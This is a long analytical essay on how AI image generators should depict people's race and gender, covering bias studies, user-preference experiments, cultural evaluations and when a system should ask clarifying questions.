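Variety would be harmful in a police lineup. A lineup mixes the suspect with "fillers", people known to be innocent, and it tests the witness's memory only if the fillers also fit the witness's description of the culprit. If all six people in a lineup fit, a witness who is guessing picks the suspect one time in six. If only the suspect and one filler fit, that rises to half the time. According to SmarterArticles' *Too Average to Be Real* (2026), a team led from East Texas A&M University won a $100,000 grant in September 2026 to study lineups with AI-generated fillers. A generator that varied the fillers' race by default would help witnesses guess which person is the suspect.

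### Roles that carry a stigma

The best-known evidence on how image generators depict people in stigmatised roles is a 2023 Bloomberg analysis. Its reporters used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and for each of "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist", 5,100 in all. They labelled gender by eye and calculated skin tone from the average colour of each face.

Women made up about 3% of the judges in the generated images, compared with 34% of real US judges. People with darker skin made up 70% of the fast-food workers, although 70% of real US fast-food workers are white. More than 80% of the inmates had darker skin. The prompt "terrorist" consistently produced images of men with dark facial hair, often with head coverings, although far-right extremists had carried out nearly three times as many deadly attacks in the United States since September 2001 as radical Islamists.

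The generated inmates are hard to compare with real ones. Bloomberg reports that people of colour are less than half of US prisoners, but its source is the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds only a small share of them. Bloomberg also suggests that the images may show five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one because state prisons hold Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. That confuses a rate with a number. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one, so a fivefold rate means roughly equal numbers of Black and white prisoners.

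Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion XL, a later version. For each of 40 prompts, such as "a convict" and "a judge", they generated many portraits, discarded those with faces tilted or turned away, and lined up the rest by the eyes and nose. They took the median colour at each point to make one composite portrait per prompt, and matched its skin to a ten-step scale on which 10 is darkest.

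| Type of prompt | Examples | Skin tone of the composites |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar (20 prompts) | Judge 6, doctor 5, lawyer 6 | 5 to 7 |
| Blue-collar (6) | Janitor 6, security guard 6, street vendor 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Marginalised (6) | Immigrant 8, refugee 8, welfare recipient 7 | 7 to 9 |
| Criminal (6) | Convict 9, felon 8, drug dealer 8 | 8 or 9 |

The lightest criminal was darker than the darkest white-collar worker, and all six criminals were men. Software that classifies expressions gave a 91% probability that the prisoner looked angry and a 99% probability that the judge looked happy, though such software may be more likely to label darker faces angry. A composite also shows only what is typical, so a viewer can't tell from the portrait of a convict whether 60% or 95% of the convicts had dark skin.

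Ding and colleagues made the portraits so that people without statistical training could see the bias. In a test with 291 US adults, one group looked at the portraits and the other at a table of figures. Both groups noticed that the criminals had darker skin, but the portrait group needed less time (56 seconds on average against 83). Among all participants, agreement that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale. The researchers measured participants' views of AI but not their views of people with dark skin. They acknowledge that the portraits could reinforce the stereotypes if people saw them without an explanation.

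Bloomberg and GLEaN both tested older open models, but any system needs a rule for these roles, and every possible rule has a drawback. Suppose 80% of a country's people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a system makes 100 pictures of doctors and 100 of thieves.

| Rule | Doctors from B | Thieves from B | Share of A's pictures that show a thief | Share of B's pictures that show a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
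| Population shares for both roles | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal shares for both roles | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal shares for doctors, population shares for thieves | 50 | 20 | 62% | 29% |
| Equal shares for doctors, no thieves from B | 50 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Using the same target for both roles gives each group's pictures the same proportion of thieves, so the set as a whole doesn't link either group with crime. But a developer who adopts equal shares to get more doctors from group B also gets 50 thieves from B instead of 20, well above the group's share of the population. Someone who sees only the thieves is unlikely to be reassured that the doctors are split equally too.

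Exempting bad roles avoids this but misstates reality in another way by implying that minorities commit few or no crimes and making the majority look more criminal. Someone also has to decide which roles are bad. If "immigrant" or "welfare recipient" counts as bad because it carries a stigma, the exemption would remove minorities from pictures of people who have done nothing wrong. Crime statistics don't easily solve the problem either, as Nizam and Davis concluded about arrest records.

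Population shares seem the least bad target for pictures of thieves, because no group then makes up a larger share of the thieves than of the population. The simplest solution is often to hide the face. Hutchinson and colleagues considered this as a general way to leave people's appearance unspecified, and it suits burglars better than most subjects because viewers can still recognise a figure in a mask and gloves as a burglar.

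### When the picture is about two people

In a picture of a police stop, the system can choose each person fairly and still produce a pairing that implies something nobody asked for. Suppose it chooses the officer and the suspect independently, and each is equally likely to be white or Black. Each of the four possible pairings then has a 25% chance of appearing.

| Officer | Suspect | Share of pictures | What a viewer might take it to be about |
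|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 25% | Racial profiling, or a claim about who commits crimes |
| Black | White | 25% | A deliberate reversal of the stereotype |
| White | White | 25% | Policing in which race plays no part |
| Black | Black | 25% | A diverse police force, or crime in a Black neighbourhood |

An audit that counted the officers and suspects in these pictures separately would find a perfect balance. But a user illustrating a leaflet about drivers' rights gets only one of the pictures, and the leaflet's readers may see a message in it.

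Mixed pairings become more common as the number of racial groups grows. With the six groups that AlDahoul and colleagues used, 30 of the 36 possible pairings (83%) put people from different groups together, so most police stops would look like encounters between races. A system could instead always give the officer and the person stopped the same race, but then it would never show the interracial stops that most of the debate about police bias is about.

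Matching real demographics doesn't produce a neutral picture either. In the 474 large US departments that Peyton and colleagues describe, about 62% of officers are white, compared with 44% of the residents they police. If a system drew officers at random from those departments and suspects at random from those residents, 35% of its pictures would show a white officer with a non-white suspect and 17% would show the reverse. These figures treat every resident as equally likely to be stopped and ignore differences between cities, so they don't describe real police stops.

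Viewers also judge the same action differently depending on who they think is doing it. ASU News' *Female police officers' use of force seen as more justified* describes an experiment in which participants watched dashcam footage that was too dark and distant to show the officer's gender or race. When participants believed the officer was a woman, they attributed her use of force more to the danger of the situation, and this went along with greater trust. Changing only the officer's gender in a generated picture could therefore change whether viewers think the force was justified.

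Propagandists deliberately choose which groups to show together. Full Fact's *An image of policemen kneeling in front of a group of Muslims* examines a picture, probably AI-generated, that people shared with a caption about traitors who bow to "Invaders". The caption depends on the contrast between the two groups. Bloomberg notes that the Republican National Committee used AI for a 2023 advertisement in which mostly white border agents apprehended migrants. A system that varied the groups at random in an ordinary picture of a border post or a police stop could accidentally produce an equally pointed image.

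### The case for variety

These problems do not justify leaving a skewed default alone, because it also gives an impression of who does what, and it gives the same one every time. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models with neutral prompts for 12 occupations, generating ten pictures per occupation with each model. The police were mostly male, and light skin dominated in most occupations. Ten pictures are too few to give precise shares, and most real officers are men too. But if a generator combines light-skinned officers with the dark-skinned criminals that Bloomberg and GLEaN found, its pictures of arrests will nearly always show a light-skinned officer arresting a dark-skinned suspect.

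Suppose a generator makes 90% of officers white and 80% of suspects Black, choosing each independently. Then 72% of its arrest pictures would pair a white officer with a Black suspect, compared with 25% if both rates were 50%. A user writing about racial profiling may want that pairing, but most other people who ask for a picture of an arrest would get it too.

Varied pictures also have a legitimate use in recruitment, such as when a police force that wants more women shows women doing the job. The audience may be more receptive than the force's leaders expect. In experiments with 1,663 participants, Peyton and colleagues found that Yonkers residents and serving officers both preferred to hire from under-represented groups. A poster with one female officer doesn't imply that half the force is female, particularly if she works there.

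What people are doing in the pictures matters as much as how many of each group appear. In 2025, a police and crime panel heard concerns about Thames Valley Police's recruitment posters. According to Henley Standard's *Concerns raised over police recruitment posters ‘feeding gender stereotypes’* (2025), "Fight crime" showed a male officer with a weapon, while "Build trust" showed a smiling female officer with two young girls. The posters would have met a rule that only counted men and women, but swapping the two officers would have removed the stereotype.

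## What do users think the pictures should show?

Researchers and developers set most of the standards for a fair default, and they have seldom asked users which mix of people they want. The most direct test is the August 2026 experiment by Richter and colleagues, who concluded that users want pictures to reflect reality as they see it. The data mostly support this, but participants often misjudged reality, and for nurses they preferred a mix closer to an even split than to the real workforce.

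### Eleven pictures of ten people

Richter and colleagues recruited 719 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. The sample was representative in age, sex and ethnicity.

Each participant first answered 15 questions about real proportions, such as how many people in ten suffer from depression. Six were about the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. The other nine were there to hide the purpose of the study.

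The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the six roles, about 120 people per role. Participants saw 11 AI-generated pictures, each showing ten people in that role, with between zero and ten women. They said which mix they found appropriate, then rated the role morally and filled in a questionnaire that measures sexist attitudes.

"Kindergartner" is an odd choice, because in American English it usually means a child. The average participant thought only 21% of kindergartners were male, so most participants probably took the word to mean a kindergarten teacher, which is what the similar German word means.

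The table shows the average estimate for each role and how participants' choices compared with their own estimates. The majority gender is the one more common in the role, so men for CEOs and women for nurses.

| Role | Estimated share of men | Chose the same mix as their estimate | Chose fewer of the majority gender | Chose more of the majority gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% | 18% | 64% | 12% |
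| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 30% | 31% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out participants who thought the role was evenly split or got its majority gender wrong.

For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average preferred share did not differ significantly from the average estimate. For the other three roles, participants wanted a more even mix than they thought existed. They thought that 80% of CEOs were men but preferred pictures in which about 66% were. For nurses, they thought that 24% were men and preferred about 34%. The shift for terrorists was smaller than for CEOs or nurses.

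Across all six roles, 26% of participants chose exactly the mix they had estimated, 14% chose ten people of the typical gender, 12% reversed the majority and 5% chose an even split. Most of the rest were close to their estimates. In all, about 59% came within one person in ten of their estimate. Richter and colleagues suspect that many of those who missed by one were trying to match an earlier answer they had forgotten. But a participant who estimated nine men among ten firefighters and then chose ten men may simply have wanted typical firefighters.

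Support for the corrective standard is probably lower than the 12% who reversed the majority. Five of the 11 pictures show a reversed majority, so someone who clicked at random would choose one 45% of the time. The share was also 13% for terrorists and 12% for thieves, and those participants are unlikely to have wanted to make up for women's past exclusion. It was only slightly higher for CEOs, at 16%. The result for the equal-shares standard is clearer, because participants chose an even split less often than the 9% expected from random clicking.

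### Who wanted what

Richter and colleagues did not find that women wanted more female CEOs than men did, or that people with sexist attitudes wanted fewer. Men and women both preferred a share of male CEOs 14 points below their estimates. For nurses, men preferred a share 9 points closer to balance than their estimates, and women preferred one 12 points closer.

A regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, gave the same result. The participant's gender and the gap in sexism scores between the more and less sexist halves of the sample each made a difference of about one percentage point to the preferred share of men. Neither effect was statistically significant.

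The participant's estimate was the only significant factor. In the regression that accounted for the type of role, people who estimated 10 points more men preferred about 4.5 points more men in the pictures. If preferences matched estimates exactly, the difference would be 10 points, but forgotten answers and the coarse scale would lower it even if everyone had tried to match the two.

The researchers also report that it made no systematic difference whether a role was mostly male or carried a stigma. This finding is less convincing because they compared only six roles. The regression put the effect of a mostly male role at 17 points, but the true effect could be zero or very large. The table suggests that the role does matter. For CEOs, 64% of participants chose fewer men than they had estimated, compared with 28% for firefighters. Perhaps people see the shortage of female CEOs as an injustice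 and the shortage of female firefighters as a fact about the job, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

### Real, or what people think is real?

Participants overestimated how mixed some of these jobs are, which is a problem for any developer who takes the study as a reason to base images on labour statistics.

| | Real share | Average estimate | Average preference | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
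| Men among nurses | about 10% | 24% | about 34% | 50% |
| Women among CEOs | about 10% (Fortune 500) | 20% | about 34% | 50% |

A generator that matched the real nursing workforce would miss the average preference by 24 percentage points, while one that always showed equal numbers of men and women would miss it by 16. Equal numbers would also come closer than matching reality for CEOs, if the Fortune 500 is the right comparison. If participants were thinking of companies of all sizes, more of which may have a female head, their preference could be much closer to the actual share of women. Averages can also hide disagreement, so few people might want exactly one-third of the CEOs shown to be women.

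Richter and colleagues did not correct participants' estimates, so their results don't show whether people want pictures to be truthful or just to look right to them. If participants had known the real figures, those who wanted truthful pictures should have asked for fewer male nurses, while those who wanted pictures that looked right to them might have kept their first choice.

The pictures may also influence what people want. AlDahoul and colleagues found that looking at six generated pictures can shift people's estimates of who does a job. If preferences follow these estimates, a generator that draws too few women could gradually lead its users to expect few women and to see its pictures as about right. Richter and colleagues list such feedback loops as a subject for future research.

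The design may also have favoured realism. The nine extra questions that disguised the focus on gender asked about real proportions too, so participants had spent the whole first stage thinking about statistics. The study covers only gender in the United States, and participants judged groups of ten, whereas a user who asks for "a CEO" often gets one person.

### Choosing a rule instead of a picture

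Equal shares were much more popular when researchers described the options in words. In the third study by Sim and colleagues, 525 US participants chose a policy for how image generators should show women and men in different professions.

| Policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers, even if they show disparities | 44% |
| Equal numbers, whatever the real ones are | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
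| More women than men, if it helps to reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerated disparities | 1.3% |

Both studies found that accuracy was more popular than equal shares and that few people wanted to over-represent women. But support for equal shares was 32% here and 5% in Richter and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Someone who liked the idea of equality but settled for four women among ten CEOs would not count as a supporter of equal shares in the picture experiment. "Equal numbers" also sounds fair in principle, while a picture of five women and five men fighting a fire may look unusual. The word "accurate" is appealing too, so the wording could have helped either side.

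The pictures participants had just seen may also have affected their votes. Most women who had seen only pictures of objects chose accurate numbers. Among women who had seen evenly split or reversed pictures of workers, equal numbers were the most popular choice. Men's choices didn't change. However, the pictures made no significant difference to how acceptable participants rated each policy, so the effect on votes needs to be replicated.

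A broader survey suggests that people see accuracy and reducing bias as compatible. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany what mattered when they chose an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans gave accuracy an average of 6.0, reducing bias 5.5 and "an aspirational view of society" 4.6. Germans gave them 5.1, 4.8 and 4.4. The lower score for an aspirational view fits the weak support for corrective pictures. But participants rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them, and the questions were about AI services in general.

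### Familiar pictures and varied ones

A person who compares finished pictures responds to much more than the number of men and women in them. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, studied this with 100 short prompts about nationalities, jobs and personal qualities, such as "a photo of a manager". They made four pictures per prompt with each of three commercial generators. The language model GPT-4o then went through a list of possible stereotypes, and each picture's score was

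score = stereotypes found / stereotypes checked

The list covered clothing, props, background and posture as well as gender and race. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the researchers made new pictures. The average score fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for jobs and 51% for personal qualities.

These figures overstate how much the people in the pictures changed, because much of the improvement came from more varied settings and from showing groups. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of alone in a studio, and all the dietitians still looked female. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, since one model both wrote the new prompts and scored the results, although the researchers agreed with about 88% of its labels when they checked a sample by hand.

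The new pictures also lost some of what the user had asked for. Pictures of "a Bangladeshi person" changed from markets and villages to cityscapes and offices that could have been almost anywhere. The score for "a felon" fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer clearly showed a felon. Barve and colleagues point out that some familiar details are useful, such as a sushi chef's traditional clothes.

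In interviews, 17 people in the United States each compared nine pairs of picture sets. They preferred the rewritten version 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. This near tie is not evidence that people are indifferent to diversity, because the two versions also differed in setting, mood and the number of people.

The interviews show why the choice was hard. When participants described what they expected before seeing any pictures, they rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. Yet one woman referred to a manager as "him" and a man referred to a scientist as "he". The same woman said she would expect a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, but was disappointed to find no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". Another participant thought the original pictures of a beautiful person, mostly white women, matched his own idea of beauty, but after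 seeing the more varied set he said it was better.

His change of mind suggests that some people accept a stereotyped picture because they haven't seen an alternative. They may also fail to notice the stereotype. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, a post from the Bavarian research institute bidt, reports preliminary findings that people consider AI fairer than human creators.

Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, tested this kind of trust in an experiment with 495 participants. Participants saw pictures of college students as less biased when they believed that AI had made them. This did not happen with pictures of older people, and participants expressed more moral outrage about these pictures when they believed that AI, rather than a human, was responsible. So people don't always trust AI to be neutral, but the result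 for students means that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that users are happy with a default.

### People looking for themselves

Participants in all these studies mostly judged pictures of other people. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) asked users to judge pictures of people like themselves. The study used Stable Diffusion 2.1 in late 2023, so the pictures are out of date, but the users' reactions are still informative.

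In a first, general test, the researchers showed 133 online workers 50 pictures of "a person" and asked them to arrange 20 of these by how well they matched expectations. The researchers also measured how similar each picture was to the other 49, to find the generator's most typical person. The two pictures that participants most often put near the top ranked only 40th and 38th for similarity. The picture that ranked third for similarity came last in 39 arrangements.

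Ghosh and colleagues conclude that users expect very different pictures from the ones they get. But users also disagreed with each other. Even the most popular picture reached the top two rows in only 19 of the 133 arrangements, so no single default person would have satisfied most of them.

The researchers then interviewed 14 users about pictures of their own nationality and gender. A British woman had expected "a person from the UK" to produce a fairly even split of men and women, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent could not identify with anyone in the pictures of Canadians.

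Two interviewees accepted being in a minority but were still disappointed. A man from an Indian city said it made sense for most of the pictures to show rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two of the 50 to look like him. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh said, "We're small but we're there." She had found no one from her community in her 50 pictures.

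They wanted a guarantee of appearing at all, rather than equal or exactly proportional shares. A generator that sampled people in exact proportion to the population would not provide this, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would be missing from 61% of sets of 50 pictures (0.99⁵⁰). A system could reserve a place for small groups in large sets, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

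Other complaints were about how people were shown, and a test that only checked whether the right group was present would have missed these problems. The generator's safety filter had blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" as too sexual. The Venezuelan interviewee was so angry about this and about the remaining pictures that she could hardly speak at first. A non-binary interviewee described the pictures of non-binary people as "women-lite".

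### What a local viewer notices

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that counts and scores miss much of what matters in AI-generated pictures of a culture. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of a wink includes what it meant, not just that someone closed one eye. In a thick evaluation, people who know a culture explain what a picture of it means to them.

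The researchers worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, judged the resulting pictures alone, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. Their comments fell into five categories:

- **Incorrectness.** Something with a known appearance looks wrong, such as the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka.
- **Missingness.** Expected things are absent, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
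- **Specificity.** The details belong to another group or region, such as the wrong style of sari.
- **Coherence.** The parts don't fit together. A Pakistani participant said women go to the Press Club to protest, but the picture showed them in jewellery, as if at a picnic.
- **Connotation.** The picture suggests something unwelcome. Pakistani men can have beards, but giving all of them beards repeats a Western stereotype.

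Only the first of these is easy to check against a reference photograph. Checking the others requires local knowledge, and participants sometimes struggled to put their objections into words.

The workshops also showed that an instruction to make images diverse can have the wrong effect in a different place. A participant from Kashmir said that image generators seemed to add women in hijabs for the sake of diversity. Most people in Kashmir are Muslim, so adding these women there shows the majority. Diversity there would mean including Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim.

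People from the same country disagreed too. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant wanted pictures of women to represent the general culture and not a small minority in Western clothes. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. Others argued about whether a picture of a Pakistani city should leave out the electricity poles and stray cats to make a better impression. Participants did not always end up agreeing, but they learned from one another, for example that people in different parts of Pakistan celebrate the same holiday differently.

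Thick evaluations are slow, and Qadri and colleagues accept that they are hard to scale up. Confident speakers may also sway the others in group discussion, though having participants judge the pictures alone first gives some protection. Developers can use the method to learn what is wrong with a picture of a Pakistani street, but not what percentage of the women in such pictures should wear Western clothes.

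### Why the answers differ

One person could give all of these answers without contradicting himself. The man from the Indian city could estimate that most Indians are rural and judge a mostly rural set of pictures appropriate. He might prefer a lively village market to a bland office when choosing between two pictures of "an Indian person". And he could still feel left out if none of 50 pictures looked like him. The first answer is about the right mix for a group, the second is about which picture he likes, and the third is about whether the generator shows people like him at all.

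Surveys and interviews also give small groups different weight. A survey of 719 Americans would include about seven members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so their wish to appear would barely affect the average. Interviews can reveal that wish, but Ghosh and colleagues asked people to look for themselves in the images, so their results can't show how many users would have minded without being asked.

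Richter and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect survey of preferences would not settle which default is right. They suggest that developers who depart from users' expectations should say openly which values they are following. Developers who follow only users' expectations are also making a value judgement, because they give no weight to the other people who see the pictures.

Preferences may also change once people have thought about them. Richter and colleagues propose showing participants the principles behind the different mixes and asking them to choose again. The case of the man who changed his mind about the "beautiful person" pictures suggests that some would choose differently, but nobody knows how many, or which mix they would prefer.

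## Should the model ask, guess, remember or offer several pictures?

The user's words and the facts of the scene often don't determine what a person should look like. A system can then use a default, involve the user, or draw on what it already knows about them. The table lists eight options for a system when the user has typed only "a doctor".

| Option | What the user sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
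| Always ask | "What should the doctor look like?" | An answer every time, even from people who don't mind |
| Ask only when it matters | Usually a picture, sometimes a question | An occasional answer and some wrong guesses |
| Offer several pictures | Four different doctors | More computing, and time to compare them |
| Draw first and state the assumption | One doctor, with a line such as "Shown as a woman in her fifties. Change?" | A line to read, and a second picture if the guess is wrong |
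| Infer from context or location | A doctor who fits the conversation or the country | Nothing if the guess is right |
| Use a stored preference | A doctor who fits earlier choices | Some setting up and some privacy |
| Let the user set the shares | Sliders or a menu for the mix of people | Several minutes of work |
| Avoid identifiable people | Gloved hands, or a figure seen from behind | A picture that may be less useful |

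A system can combine these approaches. It might infer what it can from the conversation, draw one doctor, state its assumption, and ask questions only when a mistake would be serious.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking every time is the simplest policy and probably the most annoying one, since many people who want a doctor on a slide don't mind who it is. A better policy compares the cost of a question with the cost of a wrong guess. The system should ask when

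p × C > q

where p is the chance that the default is wrong for this user, C is the cost of a wrong picture and q is the cost of the question.

Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to notice a wrong picture, reword the request and wait for a new one, but only 8 seconds to read and answer a question. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a wrong picture is above 8/30, or about 27%. These figures are invented, and a real system would have to measure them.

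A default is wrong only for someone who wanted something else, so p depends on how many users care who is shown and on what those users want. The figures in the next table are also invented.

| Request | Users who mind about gender | Default wrong for those users | Overall chance of a wrong picture | Average loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse", for a slide | 40% | 10% | 4% | 1 second | No |
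| "a doctor", for a slide | 40% | 50% | 20% | 6 seconds | No |
| "our new head of department" | 95% | 50% | 48% | 14 seconds | Yes |

If a user requests a picture of a doctor without giving a gender, the system can only guess which to show, but it shouldn't ask, because most users would accept either. It has more reason to ask about the user's head of department, a real person whose appearance the user knows and the system doesn't.

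If a button under the picture lets the user change the doctor's gender in 10 seconds, the threshold for asking rises from 27% to 80%, and there is little reason to ask beforehand. Separate questions about gender, race and age would take 24 seconds and also raise the threshold to 80%. One open question, such as "Do you have anyone in particular in mind?", would take much less time.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

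V = E[best expected result after the answer] − best expected result now

where E is the average over the answers the user might give. Take users who all have a particular gender in mind, and a default that is wrong for half of them. Without a question, they lose 15 seconds on average. If the answer always leads to the right picture, the question is worth 15 seconds, which is more than the 8 it costs. A question is worth nothing if the answer wouldn't change the picture, as with the gender of a surgeon behind a mask, cap and gown.

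Seconds leave out much of what makes a wrong picture costly. A user who notices a mistake loses half a minute, but one who doesn't may print it in a careers brochure, where it misleads applicants. The rule can include such harms if we add them to the cost of a wrong picture:

p × (C + H) > q

If the harm is as bad as losing ten minutes, H is 600 seconds and the threshold falls from 27% to 8/630, or 1.3%. Questions can do harm too. If a question about race upsets one user in 20, and being upset is as bad as losing a minute, that adds 3 seconds to q and raises the original threshold from 27% to 37%.

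The rule can be used to decide when a system should ask, but it considers one user at a time, so it can't determine which default is fair. If every user accepts a male CEO, a system following the rule will never ask.

### Teaching a model what to ask

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lists its guesses about the picture and asks the user about the important ones. Given a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, a language model infers what else the picture might contain, such as a fork, and gives each item a probability. It also lists possible values for each attribute, such as American or Indian for the cuisine, and scores how much the attribute matters. The researchers call the result a belief graph. Users can edit it directly or answer questions, and the system then rewrites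 the prompt and updates the graph.

They tested three versions. The first chooses its question with a formula, which for attributes is

score = I(thing) × I(attribute) × P(thing) × H(attribute)

where I is importance, P is the probability that the thing appears, and H here is the entropy of the possible values, which is highest when they are all equally likely. The system asks about the attribute with the highest score and offers likely answers to choose from.

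This formula could easily lead the system not to ask about a person's gender. Suppose the picture is certain to show a CEO, who has an importance of 1. The language model gives gender an importance of 0.8 and, following the stereotype, a 95% probability that the user wants a man. The entropy is 0.29, so a question about gender scores 0.23. A question about the colour of the CEO's jacket, with an importance of 0.3 and eight equally likely colours, scores 0.9, so the system would ask about the jacket instead. Even if the model rated a man and a woman equally likely, gender would score only 0.8, since two options can't have an entropy above 1.

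The second version gives the belief graph to a language model, which writes the question itself. Its instructions rule out questions that common sense could answer, so this version too could suppress a question about a nurse's gender. The third version works without the graph, using the conversation and general guidance on what to ask about, such as objects, layout and style.

In the main test, a simulated user who knew the target picture gave the system a short description and answered questions for 15 turns. A vision model then scored how well the final picture matched a full description of the target, with 1 as the best score.

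| Test pictures | No questions | Formula | Belief graph | General guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords (realistic and cartoon images) | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench (artistic scenes) | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

All three versions did much better than drawing immediately, although the paper's claim that they at least doubled the score doesn't hold for ImageInWords. The best version asked its questions without the belief graph, so the graph may be more useful for showing users what the system assumes than for choosing questions.

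The versions that asked questions also had far more information than the one that didn't. The test therefore shows that more information produces a closer picture, but not that answering questions is easier than writing a longer prompt. When people ranked the pictures by content, one from a version that asked questions came first in 79 to 87% of cases, depending on the test set. Chance alone would give 75%, because three of the four pictures came from such versions. The lead was clearer when people ranked the pictures by style, at 84 to 97%.

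Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people in North America who regularly make AI pictures. About 30% said that a model's wrong assumptions frustrated them frequently or very frequently. The paper reports that 91% thought clarifying questions could help, but a third of these chose the weaker answer "could help", which leaves about 60% of all participants who thought the questions likely or very likely to help. Participants were judging a mock-up and hadn't had to answer any questions.

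M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was

r = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

The model made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average. Most attempts would include any detail the model could guess without asking, so training mainly rewarded informative questions.

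When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

When the researchers let the model decide whether to ask a question, the untrained version rarely did. The trained versions asked many more questions but stopped too soon, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they asked a fixed number. So developers can't assume that a model will ask enough questions if it decides for itself when to stop.

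The researchers then had 76 people recreate photographs by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked, in 456 rounds.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer answers and in less time, though they read and wrote more. The gain nearly doubled but was small for both models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One reason may be that participants' first descriptions had a median length of 74 words, which leaves much less to ask about than "a doctor" does. Participants could also see the photograph and were promised a bonus for matching it. Someone who needs a picture of a doctor for a slide has neither, and may not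 have an answer to the model's questions.

Neither study separately tested questions about race or gender. The simulated users in both studies also wanted a specific picture, so these tests can't show how often real users mind who appears, which is the figure most needed to apply the rule for asking. However, M R and colleagues write in their discussion that an assistant that doesn't ask must rely on its own expectations, which can include negative stereotypes.

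### Several pictures, a stated assumption or no face

Offering several pictures lets users choose the person shown without answering a question about race or gender. The extra pictures can be made quickly. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) reports making ten pictures in about six seconds on one powerful chip.

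The pictures have to differ, however, and four draws from a heavily male default will usually all be men. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds what a set of pictures has in common and then varies it, so nobody has to decide in advance that gender or age is the problem. Starting from the user's prompt, the system adjusts a string of words until it matches the whole set as closely as possible. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", it produced "considering experienced beard apostle writing". The wording is garbled, but it shows that the generator kept drawing a bearded old man. A language model then writes new prompts that change the shared features, for example to "an elderly Asian female" or "a young Egyptian woman".

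In a test of POET on four kinds of creative task, the 28 participants found its pictures more diverse and needed fewer prompts to get a result they liked. Surprises were useful because they were looking for ideas, but the variety would annoy someone who wants the same doctor in four poses.

Four pictures also cover few of the possible combinations of traits. Two genders, six racial groups and three age bands make 36 combinations, so if all are equally likely, a user who wants a particular one has a one in nine chance of finding it. A voice assistant or a program that needs a single picture can't show a set.

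If the system draws first and states its assumption, users who disagree with the guess have to do most of the work. The statement has to describe the finished picture, because image models don't always follow their prompts. Hahn and colleagues' belief graph shows the language model's estimate of what the user wants. When the prompt leaves a trait open, the image model's pictures can differ from that estimate. For example, the graph could show an even chance of a man or a woman while the image model draws a man nine times in ten. To prevent this, the system has to choose a gender, write it into the prompt and check the picture.

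A correction should also leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In the survey by Hahn and colleagues, 71% of participants were at least occasionally frustrated by unwanted changes between versions. If changing the doctor's age also changes the room, the user may need several more attempts to fix a wrong guess, which makes it more worthwhile for the model to ask first.

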